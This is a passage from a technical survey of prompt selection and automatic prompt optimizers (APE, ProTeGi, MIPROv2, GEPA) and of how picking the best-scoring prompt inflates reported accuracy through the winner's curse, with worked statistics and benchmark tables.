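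Habba and colleagues used the data to compare ways of choosing a zero-shot prompt from a limited number of observations. Picking the best value of each prompt feature separately, by averaging over the other features, worked better than picking the whole prompt with the highest observed score, and about as well as a linear regression on the features. Picking the prompt with the highest observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of observations.

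The reason is that each wording or label style is observed far more often than each complete prompt. Without demonstrations, there are $13 \times 6 \times 7 \times 6 = 3{,}276$ combinations of wording, labels, separator and order. With 3,276 calls, each complete prompt gets one observation, but each of the 13 wordings gets 252 and each of the 6 label styles gets 546. The method relies on the features having roughly separate effects, so it could fail if, for example, one wording asks for a letter and only works with lettered options.

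The effect sizes in *DOVE* need careful interpretation because the order feature includes settings that always put the correct option first or last. A model that tends to pick the first option would score very high in one setting and very low in the other, with no change in its ability to answer the questions. This may explain much of the most striking result, where the model OLMoE's accuracy on the commonsense test HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%. Nobody can use these settings in practice, because they require knowing the answer. If the selection experiment included them, they may also have made feature-by-feature selection look better than it would with wording and layout alone.

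Adding five demonstrations consistently narrowed the range of scores, so wording matters less in a few-shot prompt. But the range was still over 20 points on every dataset that Habba and colleagues highlight, and demonstrations made little difference on some of them, such as Social IQa (questions about social situations).

### When candidates tie

Since the top few candidates are often indistinguishable, an evaluator needs a rule for ties. Arawjo's software sorts candidates into bands and treats those within a band as equal. A sensible rule is to keep the default prompt if it is in the top band, and otherwise use the simplest prompt there. Keeping the default makes the result comparable with earlier scores, and a short prompt takes less compute to run and is easier to check.

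*ESPO* (2026), a prompt optimizer, also favours shorter prompts in a tie, but it defines a tie more narrowly. It draws 20 random resamples, with replacement, from its 30 validation examples and picks the candidate that ranks first in the most resamples. It considers length only if two candidates win equally often. More resamples make the choice more stable, but they add no information beyond the 30 examples, so a prompt that does well on those examples by chance can still win.

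Suppose the default scores 71% on 200 questions, the top candidate scores 73%, and they disagree on 15% of the questions. The 95% interval for the candidate's lead runs from −3.4 to 7.4 points. The default is a reasonable choice, but the prompts might not be equally good. If a gain of 7 points would matter, the evaluator should label more examples and test only the prompts in the top band. If accuracy in a product is the only goal and the prompts cost the same to run, the top scorer is still the better choice, although its measured score is probably too high.

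## Generating instructions by automatic search

Selecting from a candidate pool can only find an instruction that somebody has already put there. A prompt optimizer also writes new candidates, usually by repeating a loop:

1. A language model proposes one or more instructions.
2. The program runs them on development examples and scores the results.
3. It keeps the best ones and drops the rest.
4. The language model uses the results to propose more, until the budget runs out.

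The model that writes the instructions can be different from the one that follows them. Optimizers differ mainly in what input they give the writing model and which candidate instructions they keep.

### Four optimizers

#### APE: inferring the instruction from examples

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) gives the writing model solved examples and asks what instruction would produce the answers. From the invented pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", the model might infer "write the opposite of the word". *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) used five pairs per task. APE tests all the proposed instructions on a few examples, then tests only the promising ones further. It can also ask for variations on the best ones, but this rarely produced a better final instruction, so the default version stops after one round of proposals.

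With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks. On three of the tasks, adding demonstrations to the chosen instruction lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened because APE had selected the instruction without demonstrations. It is therefore safer to search with the same template that the final evaluation will use.

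#### ProTeGi: editing from written criticism

ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients) shows the writing model the mistakes that the current instruction led to. In ordinary model training, gradients are numbers that indicate how to change a model to reduce its errors. ProTeGi uses a written criticism in place of these numbers.

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, give an example from a dataset of online comments. The starting instruction was "Is the following text hate speech?" One round works like this:

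1. ProTeGi runs the instruction on 64 labelled comments and collects the mistakes. One was a sarcastic comment suggesting that a lenient sentence showed Muslim lives did not matter. The correct label was "no", but the model answered "yes".
2. It shows the writing model the instruction with four mistakes at a time, and asks for four reasons why the instruction could have caused them. One reason was that the prompt assumes hate speech is always explicit and direct.
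3. It asks for a new instruction that fixes each problem. One result asked whether the text contains "language that targets a group of people" because of religion, gender or other personal characteristics.
4. It paraphrases each new instruction twice and keeps eight of all these candidates at random.
5. It tests the candidates on labelled examples and keeps the best four.

In later rounds, each of the four surviving instructions goes through the same steps, producing 32 new candidates to test. The new instruction in this example is more specific than the old one, but it does not address the criticism about indirect language. Pryzant and colleagues think the model just used its own knowledge to redefine hate speech.

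To decide which candidate to test next, one version of ProTeGi picks the prompt with the highest value of

$$\hat{A}(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}},$$

where $\hat{A}(p)$ is the prompt's score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples it has had, $t$ counts the testing steps, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for prompts with few tests. The lower confidence bound from the previous section subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead. Both make sense, because uncertainty is a reason to test a prompt further but also a reason not to rely on it yet. With 50 calls per candidate, this rule reached F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 0.85 and 0.66 on two tasks. Testing all candidates equally reached 0.77 and 0.61.

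Some edits were plainly wrong. In a lie-detection task, the original instruction was to "Determine whether the Statement is a lie (Yes) or not (No)". One rewrite began "Determine if the statement is true (Yes) or false (No)", which reverses the labels. In a task to detect attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards, the prompt misclassified a message about child grooming, and the rewrite then asked only whether a message was related to grooming. Step 5 is meant to remove such candidates.

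On average over four tasks, ProTeGi's prompts scored 15.3% higher than the starting prompts and 3.9% higher than prompts found by paraphrasing alone. The reported scores are somewhat too high because they come from whichever final candidate did best on the test set.

#### MIPROv2: searching instructions and demonstrations together

MIPROv2 generates all of its candidates before comparing them. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version, MIPRO, for programs that call a language model several times, for example to write a search query and then to answer a question. MIPRO first runs the program on training examples and saves the replies that led to correct answers as possible demonstrations. A language model then writes several instructions, using these demonstrations and summaries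 of the dataset and the program.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of prompts in a program. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each prompt, a program with one prompt has 324 combinations, and one with two prompts has about 105,000. MIPRO therefore uses a Bayesian model to decide which combinations to try. The model initially rates all choices equally. After each trial, it updates its estimate of which choices tend to appear in high-scoring combinations, and MIPRO tries those choices more often in later trials. Each trial uses a small random batch of examples. From time to time, MIPRO takes the combination with the best average score and tests it on the whole training set. At the end, it returns the best combination that it has fully tested.

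Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that choosing good demonstrations was often essential for the largest gains, while instructions mattered more in tasks with conditional rules. With a fixed pool, the trials can find better combinations of the existing instructions but cannot lead to better instructions.

#### GEPA: reflecting on traces and keeping varied candidates

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps writing new instructions during the search and gives the writing model more information than ProTeGi does. It runs a prompt on a few examples and collects the trace, which is the full record of the model's reasoning and any tools it used. It adds written feedback from the grader when available, such as a compiler's error messages. The writing model uses this information to revise the prompt. If the revision does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a separate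 validation set and adds it to the pool of candidate prompts.

GEPA also keeps prompts that do poorly on average if they do best on some example. Suppose that prompt A answers validation questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, prompt B only question 4, and prompt C only questions 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A is at least as good on every question and better on one. It keeps B but revises A three times as often, because A is best on three questions and B on one. With Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always revising the best overall prompt raised it to only 54.9.

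In one task, the model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first search's results. The starting instruction was one line telling it to write a query from the question and the summary. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice on finding the missing information. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

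### Automatic instructions compared with human ones

When *InstructEval* appeared in 2023, automatic methods were not a good substitute for a carefully written instruction. Ajith and colleagues tested 13 open models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters on nine tasks. The seven methods were:

- no instruction
- a generic instruction, such as "Complete the following task:"
- curated instructions from a public collection written by people
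- ChatGPT paraphrases of such instructions
- the paraphrases with the lowest perplexity
- APE
- RLPrompt, which builds a prompt by trial and error with a numerical reward

The study measured how far each method scored above or below the average of all methods for the same model and task. Zero-shot, the curated human instructions were best on six tasks and using no instruction was best on the other three, so no automatic method was best on any task. On two sets of factual questions, the curated instructions were 17% and 22% above average.

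When the prompt included demonstrations, an empty or generic instruction did best on five of the nine tasks. But the choice of method hardly mattered on seven of the nine, where every method was within 1.4% of the average.

The zero-shot result no longer holds in general. *InstructEval* tested base models rather than assistants, and it came before MIPROv2 and GEPA. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 500 competition maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. A manually engineered prompt scored 87.2%, not significantly higher than the starting prompt.

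This is only one optimization run, and many comparisons leave out a strong human prompt. Researchers often start from a one-line instruction, which makes it easy to show a large gain. It is therefore still unclear how often an optimizer beats a person who has spent an hour on the prompt. Ajith and colleagues also found that a method that did well for one model and task often did not do well for another, and this finding has held up better.

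### The chess benchmark

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It used 559 chess puzzles for optimization and another 559 for testing. Each puzzle requires one to five correct moves, and the model gets the position and the legal moves as text. The starting instruction was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

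The study ran six optimizers on eight models, three times each, with a ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, writing the proposals. The table shows average test accuracy in percent for three of the optimizers. Bold marks the best result in each row, which none of the other three optimizers beat. SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts, then adds either a rule or a demonstration to the prompt.

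| Model | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.0 | **5.9** |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | **9.3** | 8.6 | not applicable |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | **10.4** | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | **12.3** | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | **16.3** | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.0 | **33.9** |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | **31.7** | 31.5 | 30.1 | no change |
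| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 29.9 | **32.7** |

GEPA was best for four models and SIMBA for three, and nothing improved GPT-5.6 Luna. The gains were statistically significant only for Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite. Flash Lite's gain moved it past Luna and Muse Spark, which had both scored higher than it with the starting prompt.

The smaller gains are less certain than the significance tests suggest. A gain of 2 points is about 11 of the 559 puzzles. The tests compare repeated runs on the same puzzles, so they don't show whether the gain would hold on others. They also aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. The optimizer changed the prompt in 43 comparisons, and 14 of those were significant, while chance alone would produce about two.

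The improvement was also narrow. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against the chess program Stockfish and found no significant improvement in the average quality of their moves.

### GEPA and MIPROv2 head to head

GEPA's developers report that it clearly outperformed MIPROv2. On six tasks, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 with the starting prompts, 58.7 with MIPROv2's prompts and 65.2 with GEPA's. Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2, 47.8 and 54.9, in the same order.

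Other researchers' results are more mixed. In *SecureForge* (2026), GEPA was significantly better at reducing security flaws in code written by language models. But in *PrefPO*, MIPROv2 averaged 87.3% on nine tasks and GEPA 87.0%. On the chess puzzles, GEPA did better for seven of the eight models, but MIPROv2's 6-point lead on Flash Lite cut GEPA's average advantage to 0.6 points.

Demonstrations probably explain the Flash Lite result. Two of the optimizers in the chess study add demonstrations without changing the instruction, and they raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 and 6.9 points. With Luna, however, one of these two lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%, and the other found no improvement, so it returned the original prompt. It therefore makes sense to try a few demonstrations by hand first. If they help a lot, MIPROv2 or SIMBA is worth trying. GEPA seems a better choice when the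 grader can output an explanation of what went wrong.

### Where the gains come from

The idea behind ProTeGi suggests that an optimizer learns from its mistakes on particular questions. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving the optimizer wrong answers to learn from. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, arithmetic with invented operators, and the Web of Lies puzzles, with 30 training questions per search.

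Training on wrong answers did not significantly lower test accuracy on any of the three tasks. Leaving out the answers lowered it significantly only on Web of Lies, and only when the optimizer accepted every rewrite without testing it. Even with no training examples, asking Claude to improve the prompt raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic, but asking it to reword the prompt without changing the meaning did not. Training examples helped in some cases, mainly on arithmetic and Web of Lies.

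Melcer and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from getting the format right and from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short. This is plausible, but their tests could have missed smaller effects. With 30 searches per condition, they had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. With only five searches for the versions that tested rewrites before accepting them, the chance was 12%.

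One of their most successful prompts falsely told Claude that the Web of Lies puzzles always have definite answers, so it should never settle for "unknown". "Unknown" is sometimes correct, but a second model acting as a critic had made this claim after mistakenly marking a reply wrong. The false claim still raised accuracy because Claude had been answering "unknown" far too often. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking" because it relies on "unknown" rarely being correct. The same prompt could do badly on a dataset with more unsolvable puzzles.

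The improvement on the competition maths problems also came partly from formatting. GEPA's prompt for the DeepSeek model included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the form the scoring rule required. The measured gain might have been smaller under a more lenient rule.

But formatting and general advice do not explain everything. GEPA's advice about search queries is specific to that task, and Flash Lite's best chess prompts contained no added formatting instructions. Their text was about 78% examples and 22% advice about chess.

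### Costs and failures

Optimization is fairly cheap with an inexpensive model. The chess study cost around $800 for 141 optimization runs and their evaluation, or less than $6 per run. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA and $76 on MIPROv2 for six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA needed about 1,800 to 7,100 program runs per task, mostly to score candidates on the validation set. It also needed 90 to 450 labelled examples per task. Repeating searches often enough to compare methods costs far more. At list prices, the experiments by Melcer and colleagues cost about $42,500.

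The new prompt can also be more expensive to run because it is longer. On the chess puzzles, the starting instruction had 55 characters, while GEPA's prompts averaged up to 3,626 and prompts with only added demonstrations averaged about 4,600. But on the maths problems, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to write only the final answer after the reasoning, which cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727.

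#### Overfitting

An optimizer overfits when it improves the prompt for its training examples but not for new ones. ProTeGi's test scores peaked after about three rounds, and Pryzant and colleagues give overfitting as one possible reason. Melcer and colleagues found no sign of it with Claude, even after ten passes through the 30 training questions. This may be because newer models write a complex general prompt at the first step and gain little from later steps.

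The validation scores that GEPA and MIPROv2 use to pick a prompt still tend to overstate its accuracy because of the winner's curse. A small validation set makes this worse, and Agrawal and colleagues had only 45 validation problems for AIME, a mathematics competition.

#### Broken answer formats

Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that hurt performance, and found that a small change to a prompt can make a model's answers unreadable. Adding irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the formatting instruction lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

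A normal search would reject such a prompt because of its low score, but the problem could still appear if somebody used an optimized prompt with another model. Both the chess study and the textual-gradient study keep the formatting instructions outside the part that the optimizer can edit. This is a good precaution, as is counting the replies that the scoring software cannot read.

#### Prompts that do not transfer

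Marchenko and Somov found that a prompt that improved one model could hurt another, but the wider evidence is mixed. GEPA prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In the chess study, moving a prompt to another model raised accuracy in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. The prompt for Jev, one of the weakest models, improved all seven others.

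In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimized with DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than handwritten prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of only 36 questions, in which case one question would change a score by nearly 3 percentage points.

#### Results that vary between runs

The same optimizer can return prompts of very different quality from one run to the next. On one task in *PrefPO*, GEPA scored 69.8% with a spread of ±9.5 points, while MIPROv2 scored 77.6% ± 2.9. In the chess study, 21 of the 141 runs returned the starting prompt unchanged.

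Testing several rewrites at each step seems to help. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues found that choosing the best of five rewrites on validation questions gave significantly better prompts than accepting every rewrite, but testing a single rewrite and rejecting it if it was no better did not. Someone who has the budget should also run the whole search several times and compare the resulting prompts on labelled examples that none of the searches used.

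## How reporting the best prompt inflates a score

A prompt search picks the prompt that scores highest on the development questions. That score is too high on average, because the winner may be a good prompt but may also happen to suit those particular questions. This effect is called the winner's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by their estimated value.

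### Equally good prompts

The bias is easiest to calculate when there is nothing to find. Suppose $k$ prompts all have the same true accuracy $A$, and an evaluator tests them on the same questions. The measured score of prompt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = A + u + v_i.$$

Here $u$ is an error that all the prompts share, because some sets of questions are easier than others, and $v_i$ is the random error specific to prompt $i$. Let $e$ be the standard deviation of the total error $u + v_i$, and $r$ the correlation between the total errors of any two prompts. Then $u$ has variance $re^2$ and each $v_i$ has variance $(1-r)e^2$.

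Choosing the highest score means choosing the largest $v_i$. The shared error $u$ has no effect on the choice and averages zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average bias is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat{A}_i\right] - A = e\sqrt{1-r}\;c(k),$$

where $c(k)$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one prompt, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. For any other $k$, a computer can evaluate the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

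$$c(k) = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

With a true accuracy of 70% and 200 questions, $e$ is 3.24 points. If the errors of 16 prompts are independent, the best score is too high by $3.24 \times 1.77 = 5.7$ points on average. If $r = 0.75$, $\sqrt{1-r}$ is 0.5 and the bias is 2.9 points.

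Independent errors are unrealistic here, since two such prompts would disagree on 42% of the questions. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to 10.5% disagreement. In general, if two prompts disagree on a share $q$ of $n$ questions,

$$e\sqrt{1-r} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}},$$

so an evaluator can estimate the bias from the marks without knowing $r$. With the 15% disagreement assumed earlier for development sets, the best of 16 prompts would score 3.4 points too high on 200 questions.

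Papers often report gains of this size, and some are no larger than chance would produce. The best of Marchenko and Somov's 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments raised accuracy on the worst-off group by 1.9 points, but chance alone would produce a gain of 2.7.

### Prompts that truly differ

Now let the prompts' true accuracies vary around their average with a standard deviation of $s$, and write $e_0$ for the noise per prompt, $e\sqrt{1-r}$. The measured scores vary more than the true ones, so the best of $k$ looks better than the average prompt by

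$$\sqrt{s^2+e_0^2}\;c(k).$$

On average, only the share $s^2/(s^2+e_0^2)$ of this lead is real. With a true spread of $s = 2$ points and independent noise of $e_0 = 1.6$ points per prompt, the best of 16 prompts looks about 4.5 points better than average. The real share is $4/6.56$, or 61%, so about 2.8 points are real and 1.8 are error (figures are rounded).

The noise here is the same as in the example with $r = 0.75$, where the bias was 2.9 points. The bias is smaller here because the prompt with the highest score is more often the best one. In Smith and Winkler's simulation of three options, the bias also shrank as the options moved further apart, but it did not disappear. The winner's estimated value was too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when the options were equally good, by 0.54 when neighboring options were one standard deviation apart, and by 0.21 when they were two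 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

The evaluator may also have picked the wrong prompt. In the example with 16 prompts, the truly best prompt is on average 3.5 points above the mean, but the selected one is only 2.8 points above it. The selected prompt's score is 1.8 points higher than its own accuracy, but only 1.0 point higher than the best prompt's accuracy. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the difference between these two errors always equals the loss from choosing the wrong option, here 0.8 points. Someone who will use the selected prompt needs to correct the 1.8-point error.

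### Two meanings of "inflated"

People who call a best-prompt score inflated can mean two things. One is the statistical error, 1.8 points in the example, which disappears on average if the evaluator runs the chosen prompt on fresh questions.

The other is that a true best case has been presented as typical. The chosen prompt really is 2.8 points better than the average prompt, and it will keep that lead on fresh questions. More data can widen the lead by making it easier to find a good prompt. With 800 questions instead of 200, the noise per prompt halves to 0.8 points. The statistical error then falls to 0.5 points, but the real lead rises to 3.3.

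A company that will use the chosen prompt has no reason to subtract the part of the prompt's lead that holds up on fresh data, but readers need to know about that lead if they will write their own prompt or compare the score with that of a model on its default prompt. Perez and colleagues also object that CLIP's "zero-shot" prompts were tuned using undisclosed labels, and testing on fresh data would not settle that objection.

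Fresh questions also do not correct systematic marking errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined policies whose benefits researchers had estimated with a predictive model. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment, yet the usual evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data was not enough to prevent this, because the predictions were biased. A language model that judges answers in place of an answer key could cause a similar problem. If a prompt wins because the judge is biased toward its answers, it will probably also score too high with that judge on new questions.

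### Hu and Tang's preregistered study

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the statistical error in searches where a model rewrites its own instruction. In each of 20 rounds, a small Qwen model received its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program tested these on a selection set and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction.

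The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 questions and stayed the same throughout each search. Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 questions held out from the search. The examples of mistakes came from a third set, so a larger selection set did not also give the model more information for writing instructions.

They wrote down five hypotheses and their tests before the first run, but finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 were complete. Each combination of model, task and selection rule had eight runs. The TREC task is to sort questions into 50 types, and the Banking77 task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77. The table shows averages in percentage points. Inflation is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over a one-sentence starting instruction.

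| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The hypothesis that inflation would fall with more questions had the most support. Final selection scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The fall was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77 ($p = 0.058$).

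The other four hypotheses did worse:

- **A larger selection set leads to better instructions.** This held for both models on TREC but not on GSM8K.
- **Searching with 16 questions lowers true accuracy on Banking77.** Earlier exploratory runs had suggested this. In the new runs, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant, and half the runs lost accuracy. The selection scores in these same runs rose by 12.5 points.
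- **A stricter adoption rule, calibrated on pilot data, beats adopting whatever scores higher.** With 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points lower on average ($p = 0.06$), and it was significantly worse on GSM8K.
- **Choosing a rewrite on half of the selection set and confirming it on the other half works better.** It ended 1.6 points lower with 16 questions, which was not significant.

Knowing that the scores are inflated did not improve the search. A strict rule rejects rewrites that scored well by luck, but with so few questions it also rejects many good ones. Requiring rewrites to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level with 16 questions reduced the real gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model on TREC and by 12.3 for the larger one.

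These results come from small models on tasks with short answers, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to other settings. The inflation probably carries over better, because its formula depends on the number of questions, the number of candidates and how much the candidates differ. Hu and Tang checked the formula on nine settings by splitting the held-out questions into one part for selection and one for estimating the rewrites' true scores. With 16 questions, only 1–51% of the winning rewrite's lead over the round's average was real. Across all set sizes, the formula's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

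### Reusing the same questions over many rounds

The formula describes one choice from a fixed pool. In a loop, earlier results also determine which candidates exist and what score they have to beat. Hu and Tang found that the formula, adjusted for the adoption rule, worked well on average for instructions adopted in the first round. With 16 questions, the gains from these instructions were overstated by 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0, but the prediction was off by as much as 6 points in individual settings.

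The inflation relative to the starting instruction grew from an average of 7.6 points over rounds 1–3 to 11.8 over rounds 4–10 and 13.6 over rounds 11–20. With 256 questions, it was only 1.7 points in the last ten rounds.

One reason it did not grow faster may be what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 questions right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% has to get at least 13 right to replace it. If the rewrite's luck is independent of the current instruction's, this happens 13% of the time. A lucky score therefore makes the current instruction hard to replace, whether the rewrite is better or worse. Later adoptions overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, while the formula predicts 9.7 for fresh questions. This fits lock-in, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

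Drawing new questions every round removes the lock-in, but it also lets the search replace a good instruction with a worse one by chance. Suppose a rewrite is truly 4 points worse than the current instruction, and the measured gap has a standard error of 4 points. The rewrite will still score higher 16% of the time, and when it does, it will look about 2 points better on average. The instruction can therefore get worse at every step of a search even though each step measures as a gain.

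This matters because most rewrites were harmful. After the first round, only 4–39% improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. In a small exploratory test on TREC with three runs per method, drawing 64 new questions each round led to twice as many adopted rewrites as reusing the same 64, but a smaller final gain (14.4 points compared with 21.3).

#### How bad reuse can get

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that an analyst who keeps adapting to results on a held-out set can easily overfit to it. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if someone fixes $k$ candidates before testing them on $n$ questions, the largest error grows at most like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If each candidate can depend on earlier results, the largest error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is far worse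 for large $k$.

Suppose 101 programs answer 200 yes-or-no questions at random. The best program will score about 59%. If the evaluator then reverses all the answers of every program that scored below 50% and lets the 101 programs vote on each question, the majority vote will score about 71% on these questions, but still only 50% on new ones. Both scores on the original questions come from testing the same 101 programs, but the vote does better because it combines a little luck from each of them.

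Ordinary searches do not exploit the questions this efficiently. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions, where people had repeatedly tested models on the same held-out data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This may be because competing models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that when image classifiers are similar, a test set can be reused more times before they overfit to it, just as a high $r$ lowers the bias in the formula. A set of 16 questions protects against overfitting much less than the large test sets typical of such competitions.

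### Why a larger budget can raise both performance and bias

Testing more prompts makes the evaluator more likely to find both a good prompt and one that scores well by luck. The table continues the example with a true spread of 2 points and noise of 1.6 points per prompt.

| Prompts tested | Apparent lead over the average prompt | Real lead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
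| 100 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The real lead and the error both grow in proportion to $c(k)$. In simulations, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026) likewise found that reporting the best score overstated performance more as the search covered more candidates.

This table assumes that every prompt is tested on the same number of questions, so testing more prompts takes more model calls. If the number of calls is fixed, testing more prompts leaves fewer questions for each. For example, 3,200 calls can test 16 prompts on 200 questions each or 64 prompts on 50 questions each. The second plan doubles the noise in each prompt's score to 3.2 points. The winning prompt then appears to beat the average by almost 9 points instead of 4.5, but its real lead falls from 2.8 points to 2.5.

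Hu and Tang saw a similar pattern in two prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. They ran both on Qwen3.5-4B with 16 or 256 validation questions, five times each. These GEPA runs had a budget of 2,250 scoring calls. The reported gain is the improvement in the validation score that the optimizer uses to choose a prompt.

| Optimizer and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
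| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, the overstatement reached 26.5 points for GEPA and 6.6 for MIPROv2. GEPA's developers reported accuracy on separate test sets, so this does not mean that their published gains are wrong.

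A gain can be overstated even when the final prompt's score is not inflated, because the starting prompt's score can be wrong too. With MIPROv2 on TREC, the final prompt's score was almost exactly right on average, but the 16 questions tended to understate the starting prompt's score, so the reported gain was 5.5 points too high.

A small validation set let GEPA search much more for the same budget. It kept 91 candidate prompts with 16 validation questions and 9 with 256, but the real gains did not differ significantly. MIPROv2 had nearly the same pool of instructions with either set, so the larger set mainly improved its choice among them. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's real gain.

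Hu and Tang also did separate GEPA runs that stopped at 1,000 calls. With 16 questions on Banking77, going from 1,000 to 2,250 calls raised the reported gain from 18.8 to 22.5 points and the real gain from 1.2 to 3.7. On TREC, the reported gain rose from 38.8 to 45.0, but the real gain went from 19.2 to 18.5. The larger budget may have helped on Banking77, but on TREC it apparently only increased the bias.

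Further search is most misleading when the starting prompt is already good, because few rewrites can improve it. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best prompt of an earlier run, again with 16 validation questions. The reported gain was 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

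## Estimating performance after a prompt search

The simplest way to avoid an inflated score is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and then measure its performance once on another set not used in the search. The alternatives use the same labels more efficiently, but they are harder to carry out and interpret.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

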